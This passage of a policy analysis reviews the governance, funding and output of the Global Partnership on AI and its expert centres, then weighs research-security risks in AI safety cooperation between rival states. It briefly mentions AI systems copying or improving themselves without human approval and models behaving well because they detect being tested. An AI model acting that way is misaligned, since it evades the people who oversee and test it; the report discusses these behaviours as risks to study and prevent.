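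Consensus also makes it easier to block official work. Under the old two-thirds rule, about 10 of the 29 members would have had to vote against a work plan to defeat it, whereas now a single objection is enough. This protects small countries, but also countries with large AI companies. For example, if experts proposed an official report on dangerous failures in an American company's models, the United States could block it alone.

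GPAI's funding is now simpler. OECD countries pay for most of the secretariat through the OECD's core budget, and members that don't contribute to that budget pay €20,000 a year, 63% less than the old fee. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists 46 member countries and the EU. Eight of those countries are outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Their fees total only €160,000, so the partnership depends on the OECD's budget, which is more predictable than voluntary contributions.

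All members have equal status in the partnership's decisions, whether or not they belong to the OECD. Singapore, for instance, co-chaired the February 2026 Council meeting in New Delhi with South Korea, according to GPAI's summary (2026). But once the Plenary approves the partnership's budget, it becomes part of the overall OECD budget, on which countries outside the OECD have no vote.

### Two routes for a project

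If GPAI experts wanted to find out whether chatbots give safe medical advice in Wolof, a language widely spoken in Senegal, they could propose the work for the official programme or run it as a GPAI Associated Project.

On the official route, the study must first fit the programme of work that the Plenary has approved. The secretariat drafts an outline with the experts and takes it to the Steering Group and then the Plenary for comments. It then writes the full report in consultation with the experts, and members receive it three weeks before the Plenary discusses it. If all members agree, the OECD publishes the report with the GPAI and OECD logos. The process could easily take a year because the study goes to the Plenary at least twice, although members can decide in writing between meetings.

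For an associated project, the experts would probably approach one of the centres, and the secretariat would tell the members about the proposal. Members have three weeks to comment on the project and its use of the associated brand. The work can then go ahead, but without any money from the partnership's budget.

| | Official programme | Associated project |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The OECD secretariat, with the experts | Experts, often with a centre |
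| Members' role at the start | The Plenary approves the programme and comments on the outline | Three weeks to comment on the proposal |
| Members' role at the end | The Plenary must approve the result | No approval needed |
| Who pays | The partnership, with possible extra contributions | Usually the centre's own government or outside sponsors |
| Branding | GPAI and OECD logos | A separate associated brand |

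The centres may also propose practical projects to the Plenary and seek extra funding for work that supports the official programme. The Plenary must approve anything published under the GPAI name itself.

Before the merger, members approved projects in advance, but the experts who led a project approved its final output. Under the official route, governments make the final decision, while the associated route leaves more of that decision to the experts. Associated projects are therefore better suited to findings that some government might dislike, but governments can more easily ignore their results. Senegal's health ministry could use the Wolof test under either route, but under the associated route it couldn't claim that GPAI's members had endorsed the findings.

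GPAI's 2024 concept note gives members the right to comment on associated projects but sets out no procedure for resolving an objection. The centres might go ahead with a project despite an objection, although their governments would be reluctant to offend a member whose agreement they needed for something else. A published rule would help, such as allowing a project to proceed unless a third of the members oppose it.

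NICT ran the Tokyo Innovation Workshop of May 2025 as an associated project with CEIMIA and Inria. Japan's communications ministry and its international development agency supported it, according to the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025). The organisers surveyed experts and others beforehand to choose four themes. The participants' proposals went to the Plenary in June, and two of the ideas became associated projects in 2026.

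### From workshop to training course

The centres describe their projects as a cycle with four parts: an innovation workshop, a lab, an incubator and an academy. Governments and experts agree on a problem and possible solutions at the workshop. The lab tests an idea on a small scale. The incubator develops and pilots it with a government or other sponsor, and the academy turns what the team learned into courses and teaching materials.

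The Wolof project might begin with a workshop where Senegalese officials explain how nurses use chatbots. In the lab, researchers could write 200 medical questions in Wolof and have doctors check the chatbots' answers. If the answers were often dangerous, the incubator could help the health ministry build a larger test and try it in a few clinics. The academy could then teach officials in other countries to make their own version. If the centre stopped after the lab, it would have a research result but no evidence that any clinic could use it.

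Workshops have taken place every year since 2023, in Canada, France, Japan and Brazil. They also act as a filter. The groups in Tokyo made five main proposals:

- a network of "living labs" to share good practice in using AI
- a detailed map of how different governments' AI rules overlap
- standards and contracts for sharing data across borders
- a consortium to build datasets for neglected languages and tests of "cultural safety"
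- better access to open-source tools for making AI safe and responsible

The living labs and the work on languages became new projects, according to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*.

Both projects later changed. The living labs became an online platform that will collect and test examples from fields such as health and energy. The language project plans to produce datasets and AI models, but the OECD's short description of it doesn't mention the tests of cultural safety. Those tests would have been useful for AI safety, because the AI judges were unreliable in some languages in the joint exercise on agents. The centres may still intend to build the tests, but if they have dropped them, the project would make AI more useful to speakers of neglected languages without testing whether it harms them.

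It seems premature to call the cycle "proven", as the OECD does, or to credit it with demonstrated value, as CEIMIA's *Network of Centres for International Cooperation in AI* does. In June 2024 GPAI still described the lab, incubator and academy as proposals, and neither the OECD nor CEIMIA names a project that has gone through all four stages. A better test would be to publish which ideas from each workshop reached the lab, which found a sponsor and why the others stopped.

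### Whom do the centres answer to?

The centres work for GPAI, but their own governments control their funding. When GPAI and the OECD announced their merger, OECD officials said that those governments would continue to pay for the centres and decide their roles, according to Science|Business' *Franco-Canadian GPAI and OECD announce 'integrated partnership'* (2024). GPAI's other members can object to a centre's project, but they can't replace its director or make its government renew the funding.

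National priorities can therefore influence international work. After the 2026 workshop in Brazil, CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) described the topics as reflecting Canadian priorities. CEIMIA's director said the centre planned to align its future work with Canada's forthcoming AI strategy. This is sensible for an organisation that needs Canadian money, and some of the topics, such as AI literacy and linguistic diversity, matter in many countries. The alignment could become a problem if Canada's strategy emphasised helping companies adopt AI while most GPAI members wanted research on fraud.

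Holding the workshop in Brazil was a step towards sharing control. Brazil's science ministry invited the centres, although CEIMIA still led the organising. Ministers also hear from the centres directly. At the New Delhi meeting, they received an update on pilot projects, challenges and activities for young people, according to GPAI's summary statement (2026). However, an update provides only weak oversight unless it includes what each centre spent and which projects it abandoned.

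Other members can also nominate national AI institutes, which are public or nonprofit research organisations, to join the expert community. These institutes can run projects in their own regions with help from the centres. This could give more countries a real share of the work, which the first design failed to do. But like the centres, the institutes depend on their own governments for funding, and GPAI had no plans in 2024 to create more centres. Senegal can have an equal say in the Plenary for €20,000 a year, but to run the Wolof project itself, it would also need to pay for researchers or find a sponsor.

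## What the expert support centres have achieved

CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, reports in its *Rapport d'activités* that its projects produced 87 outputs between 2021 and March 2025, and that more than 60 organisations have tested or adopted them. Counting reports and toolkits is much easier than finding out whether a ministry or company did anything differently because of one.

### Montreal's figures

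Montreal's totals for the previous year are in CEIMIA's *Activity Report*, which makes it possible to see what changed.

| Total since 2021 | By March 2024 | By March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed money | Over C$3.5 million | C$4.0 million |
| Further support | Over C$7.7 million | C$8.1 million |
| Outputs | 50 | 87 |
| International partnerships | 203 | 327 |
| Of these, in low- and middle-income countries | 35 | 76 |

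Seed money starts a project, and other governments, charities and partner institutions add further support. By March 2025 the ratio was about 2 to 1 (C$8,144,361 to C$3,998,596).

This ratio doesn't prove that the seed money attracted the rest. If CEIMIA hadn't existed, a government that wanted a dataset might have paid another organisation to build it. The ratio also leaves out the cost of running the centre. If CEIMIA received all of the C$15 million that Canada promised over five years, the outside support comes to about 54 cents for each dollar of that funding. The ratio for the last year alone was also lower, because seed money and further support each grew by roughly C$0.4 million to C$0.5 million.

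Britain is by far the largest outside funder. It provided C$3.6 million for work on data justice and data trusts and C$2.1 million for a database on energy use, nearly two-thirds of the contributions that CEIMIA lists. (The listed contributions add up to C$8.9 million, more than the C$8.1 million total, so some may overlap or count as seed money.)

CEIMIA reports 251 international partners in one place and 327 in another. The difference of 76 matches the number of partners in low- and middle-income countries, so the smaller figure evidently excludes them. A partner is anyone who contributes money or other resources to a project, so a university that lent a researcher would count the same as a government that paid millions.

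In March 2024 CEIMIA said that 56% of its projects involved Canadian experts or organisations. A year later it put the share at 78% since 2021 and 86% for the latest year. CEIMIA had 28 projects in March 2024, so at the 86% rate it would have needed about 77 new ones in a year to raise the average to 78%. It probably changed how it counts.

The figure of 60 organisations has a different weakness because it combines testing with adoption. A ministry that tried a checklist for an afternoon would count as much as one that rewrote its purchasing rules. CEIMIA also lists its social media followers as a measure of impact. Outside auditors approved the centre's accounts, which shows only that the money was properly recorded.

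The best evidence that people use Montreal's work comes from Weave, an energy database that CEIMIA built with the Centre for AI and Climate, using British funding. It holds more than two billion rows of electricity data from over two million British homes, and people in more than 40 countries have downloaded data from it. Weave is a real achievement, but researchers can use it to study local demand for power, which has almost nothing to do with AI safety.

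### Privacy and government data

Privacy-enhancing technologies let organisations analyse data together without showing one another the underlying records. For instance, two hospitals in different countries could train a model on both sets of patient files while each kept its files on its own computers. Singapore gave C$1.5 million for a project that CEIMIA calls the first multilateral collaboration to demonstrate these technologies.

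By March 2024 the project had produced what CEIMIA describes as an introductory technical demonstration. A demonstration shows that the method can work, but the project would have had a practical effect only if an agency then shared data it had previously withheld. CEIMIA did not include the project among the four it highlighted the following year, so it is hard to tell whether any agency did so. The technology might also one day help with AI safety by letting an outside tester examine a company's private model without either side revealing its secrets.

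The project on government data came closer to practical use. Researchers first mapped the data that governments hold and the reasons they don't share it, such as unclear laws and incompatible computer systems. They then wrote a step-by-step guide with checklists, model case studies and advice on privacy. A health ministry could use it to decide whether to let researchers train a model on hospital records, and on what terms.

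Jigawa State in Nigeria, Türkiye's Digital Transformation Office, and Uruguay's agency for electronic government piloted the guide. CEIMIA says their experience led to improvements. Two of the three pilots helped countries, Nigeria and Uruguay, that don't belong to GPAI and so have no vote in it.

Piloting a general guide in three such different administrations is a sensible way to find out whether it is useful. CEIMIA's account covers what the project learned from the three governments but not what they did afterwards. If Jigawa released a dataset because of the guide, and someone built a useful system with it, that would matter more than another round of improvements to the guide. According to the OECD, the centres plan workshops for GPAI's members in 2026. They could start by publishing what happened in the three pilots.

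### Detecting AI-generated content

GPAI's strongest claim to have influenced a law comes from its group on social media, part of the responsible AI programme that Montreal supported. The group wanted the public to be able to check whether a text or image was AI-generated. It argued that reliable detection was realistic if the law required companies to build support for it into their generative models.

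*Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a company can make its model's output detectable. The company can add a watermark, a hidden pattern that a detector recognises. In a text, the model might choose certain words slightly more often than a person would. The company can instead keep a private log of everything the model produces, which the detector can search for a match. Cortés and colleagues expect a mixture of the two to work better than either alone.

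Rewording a text can weaken its watermark. The company might still find a close match in its log, but this requires storing what its customers generate, some of which will be private. Neither method helps much with models that people download and run themselves, because users can remove the watermark and no company sees the output.

Cortés and colleagues say that the group's discussions with the European Parliament and the European Commission led to additions to the EU's AI Act. They point to Article 50(2), which requires providers to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The wording is close to the group's proposal, although it doesn't expressly require companies to give the public a detector. The timing also fits, since the group published its report in 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act. The report also came up at a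 US Senate hearing where Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote it, gave evidence.

The claim does not come from a neutral source, since Alistair Knott, the lead author of the group's later papers, also co-wrote the report that credits the group with changing the law. Watermarking was a familiar idea by 2023, and EU lawmakers could have arrived at a similar rule after talking to other researchers or to companies. The group probably helped, but this evidence doesn't show whether Article 50(2) would have been different without the group's work. A statement from one of the negotiators would do much to settle the question.

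The group has since begun to consider who would use a good detector. Some organisations would have their own reasons to use one. A newspaper, for example, would want to avoid publishing a fake photograph. Others might prefer not to know, and the group suggests that new rules may be necessary for them.

### Mentoring and work in Africa

Scaling Responsible AI Solutions, which began in 2023, pairs experienced mentors with teams that are building AI products. A team with an app that advises farmers might learn how to protect the farmers' personal data or check whether the advice is worse for women than for men. In 2024 CEIMIA extended the programme to West Africa with money from IDRC, the Canadian development funder that also supports the safety hub in Cape Town.

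Forty African mentors took a course of about ten hours on subjects such as AI governance, evaluation and gender equality. About 20 of them now lead the African part of the programme with IDRC and the African Centre for Technology Studies. This is probably the most encouraging detail in the record, because local people can continue the programme if Canadian staff move to other work.

CEIMIA says that the teams gained essential skills, but it is judging a programme it ran itself. The centres recruited a third group in 2025 and could measure the programme's effect fairly cheaply by asking an independent expert to compare those teams' products with those of teams that narrowly missed a place.

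The rest of the African work is at an earlier stage. CEIMIA published a strategy for the continent in September 2024, and people had downloaded it almost 300 times by the following year's report. The strategy includes helping African Union countries write national AI plans.

CEIMIA's director also lists the launch of a laboratory at the University of Yaoundé II in Cameroon among the year's achievements. But according to a later section of the same report, there had been a feasibility study, and experts would meet in April 2025 to discuss the "future" laboratory. It should count as a plan until it has staff and a budget.

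More people in poorer countries are taking part. CEIMIA counts 229 researchers from 13 low- and middle-income countries since 2021, including 107 in the latest year. It doesn't say how many led a project or chose its subject, which would be a better sign of influence than the total.

### Tokyo's safety project

The centres' most direct attempt at AI safety is Tokyo's first project, Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE). According to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *SAFE Project*, the experts were to find out who was working on safety solutions, assess how well those solutions worked, and present the best ones to governments.

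The centre invited about 400 experts to apply and chose 18, who first met in October 2024. They held seven working group meetings, and the project was over by the end of the year. In only three months, a few volunteers could review existing work, but they could hardly test it.

The project produced two reports. Cortés and colleagues wrote the first, which reviews what AI safety institutes and companies were doing and makes eight recommendations. The most practical is that accident reports should record which part of a system failed (the person, the data, the model or software, or the computers it ran on) and use engineering measures such as the average time between failures. A hospital could act on a report like that, because bad data and a broken server need different repairs.

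Other recommendations are much vaguer. One describes AI safety as the pillar of a future society, and another is that governments should protect human creativity as a human right. A third is that governments should challenge companies to stop developing AI agents. That is a serious demand, but the recommendation doesn't specify which agents are too dangerous or what would make it safe to resume development.

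The report also needed another edit. Its foreword mentions ten recommendations and a Paris summit in February 2024, but the report makes eight recommendations and the summit took place in February 2025. The placeholder "PROJECT NAME: REPORT TITLE" is still on its pages. An official who noticed these errors might wonder how carefully anyone had checked the rest.

The second product is more useful. *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (Hodes and Corruble, 2025) describes an online database that links each risk to possible safeguards and the people developing them. An official worried about AI-assisted hacking could look up the known defences and see which problems still had none. ITEdgeNews reported that the database covers more than 80 types of risk and over 200 solutions. The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center says in *Development of a Toolkit on AI Safety* (2025) that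 more than 500 organisations have studied the risks and countermeasures involved.

The researchers built the database mainly by reviewing papers and existing collections, so it does the first of SAFE's three steps well. It can't do much for the second, because an official can learn from a literature review that someone has proposed a safeguard and what they found, but not whether the safeguard would withstand a determined attacker.

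Organisations outside both the Tokyo centre and GPAI did much of the work. The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai led it, and CeSIA, a French safety organisation, carried out most of the research. A Beijing institute also contributed. The Tokyo centre, the Dubai school and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, funded the work. Neither China nor the United Arab Emirates is a member of GPAI, so the Tokyo centre attracted partners that GPAI itself had not.

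The experts had finished by early 2025, but the reports didn't appear on the OECD's website until that September (GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center, 2025). The centre calls SAFE a direct OECD project. Both reports, however, carry a notice that the members of GPAI and the OECD did not approve them, because the experts had planned the work before the merger.

The Dubai school has since expanded the database under the name GRASP, and one aim is to add it to the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, which would help officials find it. The database will also need funding for regular updates, because an official who relied on an old entry could miss a better defence or trust one that researchers had already broken.

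### What Paris has done

Inria's centre began with the future of work, which is still its clearest subject. The AI@Work Labs Network connects laboratories that study how AI is changing employment. According to the OECD, the network produced a report in 2025 mapping the field, and plans to add laboratories and begin joint research in 2026.

So far, the network has mainly identified who is working on the subject, which could save a labour ministry some time. Laboratories in several countries could also together answer questions that none could answer alone, such as whether the same software replaces clerks in France but helps them in Japan. It is too early to judge whether these joint studies will happen and whether a government or employer will use them, and the network's success depends on both.

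Paris also runs the AI Grand Challenge, part of a student programme that began in 2021. Montreal's part is called SimuvAction, and students with the Tokyo centre do field research. The students share their work in online discussions and produce blogs, videos, policy briefs and some technical tools. The contacts they make may well lead to later partnerships, which the centres could check by asking the first students where they work now and whether they still collaborate with anyone they met.

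Both projects concern responsible AI rather than AI safety. Paris also helped the other centres by hosting the second innovation workshop in 2024, which led Montreal, Paris and Tokyo to sign a cooperation agreement.

### What became of the workshop proposals

Attendance at the annual innovation workshop rose for three years and then fell by more than half.

| Year and place | Participants | Countries | Main subjects |
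|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Montreal | About 110 | 18, counting government delegates only | Generative AI and the environment |
| 2024, Paris | About 120 | 24 | AI safety, wider access to AI, sustainable farming |
| 2025, Tokyo | Over 170 | 41 | AI in the Global South, matching up national rules, languages and cultures, open-source AI |
| 2026, Brazil | 75 | Over 15 | AI literacy, international cooperation, control of data, cultural and linguistic diversity |

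The 2025 figure includes people who took part remotely. Only 137 were in Tokyo, according to the ITU Association of Japan, so in-person attendance fell by about 45%. Twelve groups worked in parallel in Tokyo, and a smaller meeting could easily produce better plans, so the drop may not matter much. But fewer governments had a chance to suggest a project, since officials had made up 44% of the participants in Tokyo.

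What happened to the proposals is hard to trace, which is more worrying. The Paris workshop, which had AI safety as one of its themes, produced ten project ideas with plans for carrying them out. CEIMIA reports the number of ideas produced but not which ones went ahead.

The Tokyo proposals are easier to trace. Shortly after that workshop, OECD's *Advancing human-centric AI* listed four kinds of follow-up work:

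- a policy toolkit for developing countries
- guidance on governing open-source AI
- pilot projects on datasets in many languages
- ways to compare countries' AI rules

The third became one of the two new projects for 2026. The toolkit already existed, and the promise was only to develop it further. According to *CEIMIA in Action* (Le Peuch, 2026), CEIMIA presented a new report comparing AI regulations in October 2025. But it had delivered a framework for such comparisons by March 2024, more than a year before the Tokyo workshop, so the idea did not originate there. Open-source guidance is not among the 2026 projects that the OECD describes.

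Most workshop ideas ought to fail, since participants can't know after two days which ones will get funding and a willing government. If the centres published a short list of abandoned ideas and why they were dropped, participants in the next workshop could avoid proposing them again.

### The 2026 projects and the centres' mandate

The centres are supporting nine projects in 2026. The OECD describes seven of them, which fall into five subjects.

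| Subject | Projects |
|---|---|
| Sharing data | The guide for governments; VIADUCT, which looks for fair and legal ways to share data for training AI |
| Putting responsible AI into practice | The mentoring programme; an online collection of good practice called Living Labs for Impact |
| Work | The AI@Work Labs Network |
| Education | The student programme |
| Language and culture | Datasets and models for neglected languages |

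None of the seven is mainly about testing or aligning advanced AI models. The two that the OECD leaves out could be, but the OECD would probably have included them in its list of highlights if they were.

This is a fair reading of the Montreal and Paris centres' mandate. They exist to turn principles of responsible AI into practical projects, and their official mission mentions safety alongside responsibility and trust. They have no special access to companies' unreleased models, and AI safety institutes in Canada, France and Japan already test models, so a second, weaker set of tests would waste money.

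The Tokyo centre, by contrast, exists to support the G7's principles for advanced AI, and it described SAFE as its core mission. When SAFE ended, the centre promised a new project on generative AI for 2025. The language project may use generative models, but its purpose is to include more cultures, so it is not an obvious successor to SAFE, which was about whether such models are safe.

The closest recent work was an online G7 workshop on applying the same principles, which CEIMIA in Montreal organised in July 2025 (Séguin, *CEIMIA in Action*, 2025). Small companies, AI specialists and standards bodies discussed a set of tools to help businesses manage the risks of AI they had bought. Such tools could prevent some accidents, but most of these businesses can't change how the underlying model behaves.

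The centres could do useful safety work without special access. They have contacts in dozens of countries, including many where few people test AI systems, and could recruit fluent speakers of languages such as Hausa to check publicly available chatbots for dangerous advice.

### Was the work useful?

Brookings argued in 2024 that GPAI had produced few useful results. Montreal has produced 87 outputs, but the record on usefulness is mixed. Weave has users in many countries, the mentoring programme has trained people who now run part of it, and three governments have tried the data-sharing guide. For most of the other outputs, public evidence shows little more than that they exist.

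Brookings also wrote too early to assess all of the centres' work. CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, counts 35 outputs in the year to March 2025, and the SAFE database came later. CEIMIA was also not responsible for all of GPAI's problems, since a government could ignore even a well-managed project if it had never asked for it.

The social media group's proposal may have affected a law that covers every large AI company operating in the EU. If it did, the proposal would be GPAI's most important result. But it was a policy recommendation, and some members wanted GPAI to avoid making those.

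Brookings was probably too harsh about responsible AI, where at least a few projects have found users. Its criticism is more justified on AI safety, where the centres' main contributions after more than five years are a good database and a possible influence on one article of the AI Act.

These judgements rest largely on what the centres and their own experts have written, and an independent evaluation could improve on them at little cost. An evaluator not paid by any of the three host governments could choose 20 of Montreal's 87 outputs at random and ask the organisations that supposedly used them what they did differently. If none of the 20 had changed anything, the true share of outputs that made a difference would very likely be below 15%. If eight or ten had, CEIMIA would have a much better argument for renewed funding than the number of its partners. Paris and Tokyo have few enough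 projects that the evaluator could check all of them in the same way.

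## Research security and cooperation between rival states

A Beijing institute contributed to the Tokyo centre's database of AI risks. A literature review of this kind carries little danger, but other joint work could help a foreign army or show a partner how to break into a power station. Research security means the rules and checks meant to stop foreign states or militaries from gaining sensitive knowledge through research cooperation. Most of these checks concern the partner's identity and the project's broad field. Bucknall and colleagues argue that few of them consider the specific features of a given technology, and they propose four risks to look for in AI safety research.

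### Four risks

Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This makes a chatbot both safer and more useful, so two universities that improved the method together could also advance dangerous abilities. A government that wants those abilities for itself will dislike such a collaboration, and one that fears them may not want its researchers to do the work even without a foreign partner.

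A leading country also has to consider whether a project helps its rival catch up. The rival might apply the results, or it might gain more from the know-how, data or computing power that its researchers receive during the project. Even a project that adds nothing new to the field can teach one partner what the other already knew.

Joint work can also expose secrets outside AI, such as how a country protects its electricity grid. And it can let a dishonest partner do harm, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) in software that both countries will use.

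Bucknall and colleagues don't claim that their list of risks is complete. Many universities would also care whether a partner's government might use the results to monitor its own citizens, but the list leaves this out because it covers the strategic interests of states. Their analysis compares the risks of research areas but not the benefits, so an area can do well in it without being worth much funding.

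### Why verification and protocols do best

Bucknall and colleagues consider the four risks in four areas of research. Verification methods check claims about an AI system or the resources behind it, such as the amount of computing used to train it. Protocols are agreed procedures and standards. Infrastructure means the computers and software that safety researchers use. Evaluations measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

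| Area | Advances AI overall | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely in most cases | Low if both sides already know the facts being checked | Possible, through chip designs or site visits | A partner could hide a flaw in the method |
| Protocols | Very unlikely | Minimal | Low if the text stays general | No direct route, but a state can bend standards to suit itself |
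| Infrastructure | Possible, though the addition may be small | Possible | Depends on whether it builds on national systems | Serious: misuse of computers, or tampering |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Possible, through techniques that improve performance | High for cyberattacks, low for biased answers | Low for a shared dataset, higher for access to models |

Verification does well because it mostly confirms or refutes something a party has already claimed. Bucknall and colleagues compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly unarmed aircraft over their territory with sensors of a fixed resolution. The country below could inspect the aircraft first, or insist on supplying its own. Everyone knew in advance how much the other side would see. (The United States and Russia have both since left the treaty, so good technical design doesn't guarantee that an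 agreement will last.)

Verification still carries risks. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also learn how the building's security works, and a partner could plant a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Researchers can reduce both risks by publishing the code, paying outsiders to find faults in it, and using proposed methods that don't depend on the details of a particular chip. Working together also makes the result easier for both sides to trust.

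Protocols carry even less technical risk, since they record what all the parties already know, but they can cause political problems. World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese organisations have pushed standards through an international body, and China has then used these rules to justify imposing those standards on foreign companies, though they regard such cases as exceptions. A more common problem may be that negotiators weaken a scientific text until every government can accept it.

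Shared infrastructure is harder to contain because a computer that runs safety experiments can also run other work. Bucknall and colleagues argue that a rival would struggle to gain a large advantage on a shared system without the other users noticing. That seems too optimistic, because researchers can learn to run a large cluster and then use that knowledge at home, where the other users cannot see what they do.

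Evaluations have a similar problem, because the methods testers use to get the best performance from a model can also help developers make models stronger. For instance, testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some models.

Risk can vary more within an area than between areas. A joint study of whether test questions had leaked into a model's training data would count as evaluation but reveal almost nothing sensitive. A protocol for protecting model weights could be more dangerous if the negotiators described the weaknesses of their current defences. Universities should therefore assess each project against the four risks and treat the area as a rough guide. The ratings are also expert judgements that nobody has checked against what went wrong in past projects.

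### Two projects compared

Suppose a university in California and one in Beijing want to develop a way to prove how much computing a company used to train a model. Governments would need something like this to enforce a limit on training. The work would be unlikely to make any model more capable, and it would do little to help either side catch up.

The main concern with a joint project on verifying computing use is that it could expose secrets, because a method that works on real hardware may require detailed knowledge of that hardware. The partners could avoid this by using older chips with public documentation and a simulated data centre. To guard against hidden flaws, each university could ask a separate team at home to attack the method, and both could publish the code. The project looks reasonable under those conditions, but it might still fail, since verification methods are at an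 early stage and would have to survive physical tampering.

If the same universities wanted to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a set of difficult questions would give anyone trying to build a dangerous system a way to measure progress, even though it wouldn't itself improve the model. The testers would need techniques for drawing out the model's full abilities, and perhaps a version without safeguards. They would also need secret knowledge about weapons, which makes such tests hard to share even with allies. Publishing the code and questions would make this project more dangerous, although it made the first one safer.

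Each side could still run its own biological tests privately and discuss only general methods, such as how to tell whether a model is behaving well because it has detected that it is being tested. Researchers have also built early versions of secure environments that let one party test a model without revealing the questions. If these become reliable, they would reduce the risk of exposing the test data, but not the risk that comes from having a dangerous measuring tool.

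### What a university has to check before signing

The Californian university would first need to check the Beijing university, the laboratory and the individual researchers against government lists, and find out whether any of them worked for the military. Checking only the university's name isn't enough, because a famous university can have one department that does harmless mathematics and another that designs missiles.

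Export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. In the United States, showing controlled technology to a foreign researcher can count as an export even if it happens inside the country. Research that the university intends to publish is mostly exempt. But the exemption doesn't cover controlled equipment or confidential information that a company supplies for the project, and a university can lose the exemption if it lets a sponsor veto publication.

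The university next has to check its funding conditions, because a grant may forbid work that the law allows. It also has to disclose foreign money and its researchers' foreign posts. A professor who forgets to mention a part-time appointment in Shanghai can get into serious trouble even if the research is harmless.

At the end of 2025, the main rules in three countries were as follows.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
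|---|---|---|---|
| Partner screening | Federal lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List | The university's own checks, with advice from a government team; security clearance for many foreign researchers in sensitive fields | A public list of more than 100 research organisations in China, Iran and Russia |
| Export controls | Licences for controlled technology, including some sharing inside the country | Licences for controlled technology going abroad, with exemptions for basic research | Permits for controlled technology going abroad |
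| Funding conditions | No federal research grants for members of "malign" foreign talent programmes | Funders expect checks on foreign partners | No federal grant in a sensitive field if a researcher on it has ties to a listed organisation |
| Disclosure | Foreign gifts and contracts of $250,000 or more a year; lower limits for some funders | Registration of activities directed by certain foreign states | Researchers' affiliations and funding, where the rule on sensitive fields applies |

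Canada's rule is the easiest to apply. AI is on its list of sensitive fields, so a team with a member from a listed university can't get a federal grant to advance AI. The rule took effect for the main funding agencies in May 2024, and a form of it applied to the joint call with France. But the rule is blunt, because it treats a proof about a model's safety much like work on military drones if both aim to advance a listed technology.

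Britain relies more on case-by-case judgement. Its government can intervene in particular deals under the National Security and Investment Act, and in 2022 it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. Officials can consider the details of each deal, but a university may not know whether a deal is allowed until it asks. In July 2025 Britain added a register of foreign influence, whose strictest duties at first covered Russia and Iran but not China.

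The United States has the most rules and changes them most often. In March 2025 the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List. Americans may still meet its researchers or read its papers, but they need a licence to send it software or equipment that the export rules cover. In April 2025 the Justice Department began restricting transfers of large sets of Americans' sensitive personal data, such as health records, to China and several other countries, with exemptions for some research. Later that year the National Science Foundation started requiring security training for senior researchers on its grants.

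On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A university that plans to give a partner in Beijing remote access to its computers should now take legal advice first, even for an experiment with no military use.

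The Chinese partner must follow China's data security laws, which restrict what data can leave the country. China's broad anti-espionage law also gives researchers a reason to be careful about what they share. A project plan that depends on Chinese user data should therefore include an alternative in case the authorities refuse to let the data leave.

Bucknall and colleagues take no position on whether existing checks are sufficient, but they note that rules which seem adequate when nobody considers a technology sensitive can become inadequate once its importance for national security is clear. A university should repeat its checks during a long project, because a partner or method that is harmless in the first year may not be harmless in the third.

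### The scientists' dialogues and the Singapore Consensus

Researchers can also meet without signing a contract. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are "track-II" meetings, in which people outside government discuss problems that concern their governments. They began at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023 and continued in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025. Regular participants include Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, Stuart Russell at Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang at Tsinghua.

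In Beijing the scientists proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice they added proposals for verification and emergency preparedness. In Shanghai they focused on keeping advanced systems under human control and asked developers to show that their models were safe before releasing them.

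These are substantial points for people from rival countries to agree on. But the participants already cared about AI safety, so their agreement is weaker evidence of what the two governments would accept. The statements are also not binding, and the global research fund proposed in Venice does not appear to exist.

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities resembles a work plan. It sorts research into assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and controlling systems once they are in use. It came out of a meeting in Singapore in April 2025 of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from Tsinghua, MIT, Berkeley and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and staff from leading AI companies and safety institutes.

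The document also identifies work that competitors would want to share. A company may keep a better training method to itself, but it gains when everyone has a good way to detect dangerous models, because one company's accident could bring regulation or public anger on all of them. Bucknall and colleagues apply much the same reasoning to states and arrive at similar subjects, including verification.

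Joint research that followed is harder to identify. Bengio, Yao, Zhang and others published a paper in *Science* in 2024 on managing extreme risks from AI, but they had released a draft in October 2023, the same month as the first dialogue, so the meeting can't have prompted it. It is also a policy proposal rather than an experiment. Neither the dialogues nor the Singapore Consensus came with a grant programme that would pay a laboratory in Berkeley and one in Beijing to work together.

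Bucknall and colleagues' paper comes partly from this community. Two of its authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, and Bengio is another author. They cite the Venice meeting as evidence of interest in verification. Their reasoning is open enough for readers to judge it on its merits, but they have a stake in cooperation. It is also telling that none of them is at a Chinese institution, since the paper is about cooperation between rivals.

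### Restrict or protect?

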